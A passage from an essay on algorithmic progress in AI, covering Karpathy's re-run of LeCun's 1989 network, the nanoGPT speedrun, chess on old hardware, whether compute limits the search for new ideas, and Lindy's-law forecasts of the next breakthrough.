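| All of these, plus seven times as many images | 1.25% |

With the same images and a network of the same size, modern ideas removed about 60% of the errors. Training took about four times longer, which would have meant 12 days in 1989, but LeCun's group could have done that. More images without the new methods reduced the error only to 2.7%. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that if he went back to 1989, he would soon need a bigger computer.

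The nanoGPT speedrun is a similar test on language. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, until its error falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. A post by Wang (2026) reports a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026, which raises the factor to about 35.

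A factor of 31 in 22 months is 6.5 a year, close to the central estimate from the Llama comparison. But progress was very uneven, with a factor of 15 in the first eight months and a factor of 2 in the next fourteen, since contestants had reached 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Some of the gains came from running more calculations per second on the chips, for example by using less precise numbers, rather than from learning more per calculation. METR warns that what helps a network with 124 million weights may be quite different from what matters above 100 billion.

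Training the full-size GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, according to a calculation by Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). In January 2026, Karpathy could beat its test score for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year through improvements in chips, methods and data combined. Ho's 2024 study found a faster rate of improvement from methods and data alone. The difference makes sense if the biggest savings appear only in much larger models.

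Chess is the clearest case of new ideas tested on old hardware. In 2020 Michael Hippke limited Stockfish 8, a chess program without a neural network, to the amount of calculation older computers could do. With the power of a 1997 home computer, it would still have had a rating of about 3,000, higher than any human player has reached. He estimated that it would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100 MHz machine from 1994. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it needed special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second.

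Hippke estimated that the better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. Chess in the 1990s therefore had a hardware overhang, meaning that home computers could have beaten the world champion if anyone had known how to program them. He also found that neural chess programs lost more of their strength on slow machines than hand-written ones did, so the result may not apply to neural networks.

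The split was more even across several fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* summarises Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Grace thought these figures were probably optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

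### Whether finding ideas takes compute

Karpathy had a hidden advantage in his experiment because he could test an idea in a few minutes. A hundred runs of the original network would have taken him two and a half hours, but LeCun's group 300 days. Stockfish's developers similarly test proposed changes in thousands of games on volunteers' computers, which nobody could have done in 1994. People therefore needed newer computers to discover some algorithms that old computers could have run.

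In 2025, Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with either the compute used to train GPT-2 or only eight H100 chips. By this estimate, a shortage of compute would have slowed the search for ideas but not stopped it.

Also in 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how well one can replace the other. An elasticity of zero means the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, while a value well above 1 means each can largely make up for a shortage of the other. One version of their analysis gave 2.58. Another, which accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models, gave about zero.

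The two elasticities imply very different growth in research output. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important, and AI systems multiply the number of researchers by 1,000 while compute stays the same. The standard formula gives about 330 times as much research output with an elasticity of 2.58, and no increase with an elasticity of zero. Data from four companies over about ten years are too limited to show which elasticity is right.

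The main reason to expect a strong limit is that small experiments can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a method whose advantage grows with compute may look no better than existing methods, or even worse, in a small test, so someone might already have tried the missing algorithm and dropped it.

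More recent work tends to suggest that compute is hard to replace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress mostly favoured large models, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up. Even a sudden leap in research would then bring limited gains until someone built more data centres. Epoch AI's article also predicts that compute will be a serious bottleneck, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would improve methods about 100,000-fold in a year.

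Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a small real example of machines doing the research. For two weeks, AI agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The company reports that they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of chip time. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990, which works out to about 170 runs for each step saved. The agents might have done better on a newer problem, since people had already worked hard on this one.

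Better data may be easier for automated researchers to find. Ryan Greenblatt, cited on the Dwarkesh Podcast, observes that they could have found many past data improvements by training a model on each candidate dataset and keeping the dataset that worked best. These trials also use compute, but they don't require deep insight.

This complicates the know-how claim, which is about the compute needed to run the right algorithm. Existing machines might be fast enough to run it, but recognising it among all the wrong ones could still take far more computing.

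### Two forecasts from history

In his November 2026 essay *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks compares neural networks with steam power. People first used steam engines on a large scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a separate condenser made the engines efficient enough to drive factories. By about 1838 steamships could cross an ocean at a profit, and the steam turbine followed in 1884. But other engines beat steam in cars, and steam was unsuitable for aeroplanes and rockets. Brooks concludes that new technologies have eventually replaced all past ones. Since successors take decades to become practical, he wants people to work on them now.

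The history of steam power is a good reason not to assume that networks can do everything. It is too vague to be much use as a forecast, because Brooks gives no date and says nobody knows how far current methods can go. People found new uses for steam for almost two centuries, and networks might reach AGI in much less time. Brooks also notes that steam turbines still generate electricity from coal, gas and nuclear fuel. Steam kept working where it had worked before but failed at new tasks such as flight, so the comparison counts against networks only if some part of general intelligence is as unsuitable for them as flight was for steam. The condenser and the turbine were great inventions within steam power, much as the transformer was within neural networks.

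In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used history to put dates on the next breakthrough. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough of a given size came *t* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years is:

*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three more years for an equally big idea is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one comes sooner. For a breakthrough the size of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. He therefore argues that anyone who thinks AGI needs one more idea of either size should allow a 25% chance of that idea arriving within three to five years.

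The result depends almost entirely on which past breakthrough we compare the next one with:

| Comparison | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

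Alexander uses the two middle rows because he expects AGI to be some kind of neural network, like the brain. Someone who agrees with Brooks that we may need something other than networks should look at the last row or beyond it. The rule also doesn't account for how hard the missing idea is. Alexander thinks the rule is too cautious if anything, since AI research has far more people than it used to and will soon have more help from AI. But a breakthrough as big as the transformer may not be the one AGI requires, so 25% is the chance of a breakthrough that big, not the chance of AGI.

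His second prediction is that scaling will continue from wherever language models stop. In the past, he says, new methods were useful because they let scaling continue after an old method had stopped turning compute into results. The comparison between LSTMs and transformers supports him, since the transformer's advantage grew with every increase in compute. It also fits badly with Ilya Sutskever's division of progress into separate periods. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with research returning from 2026. But compute grew rapidly in both periods, and the Chinchilla correction and reasoning models both came during the second.

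If scaling stalls, Alexander expects only "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try the proposals they already have. This is the weakest part of his forecast, because small-scale tests can miss a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. Laboratories might therefore have to spend a great deal on testing each serious candidate, and the right method might not be among them.
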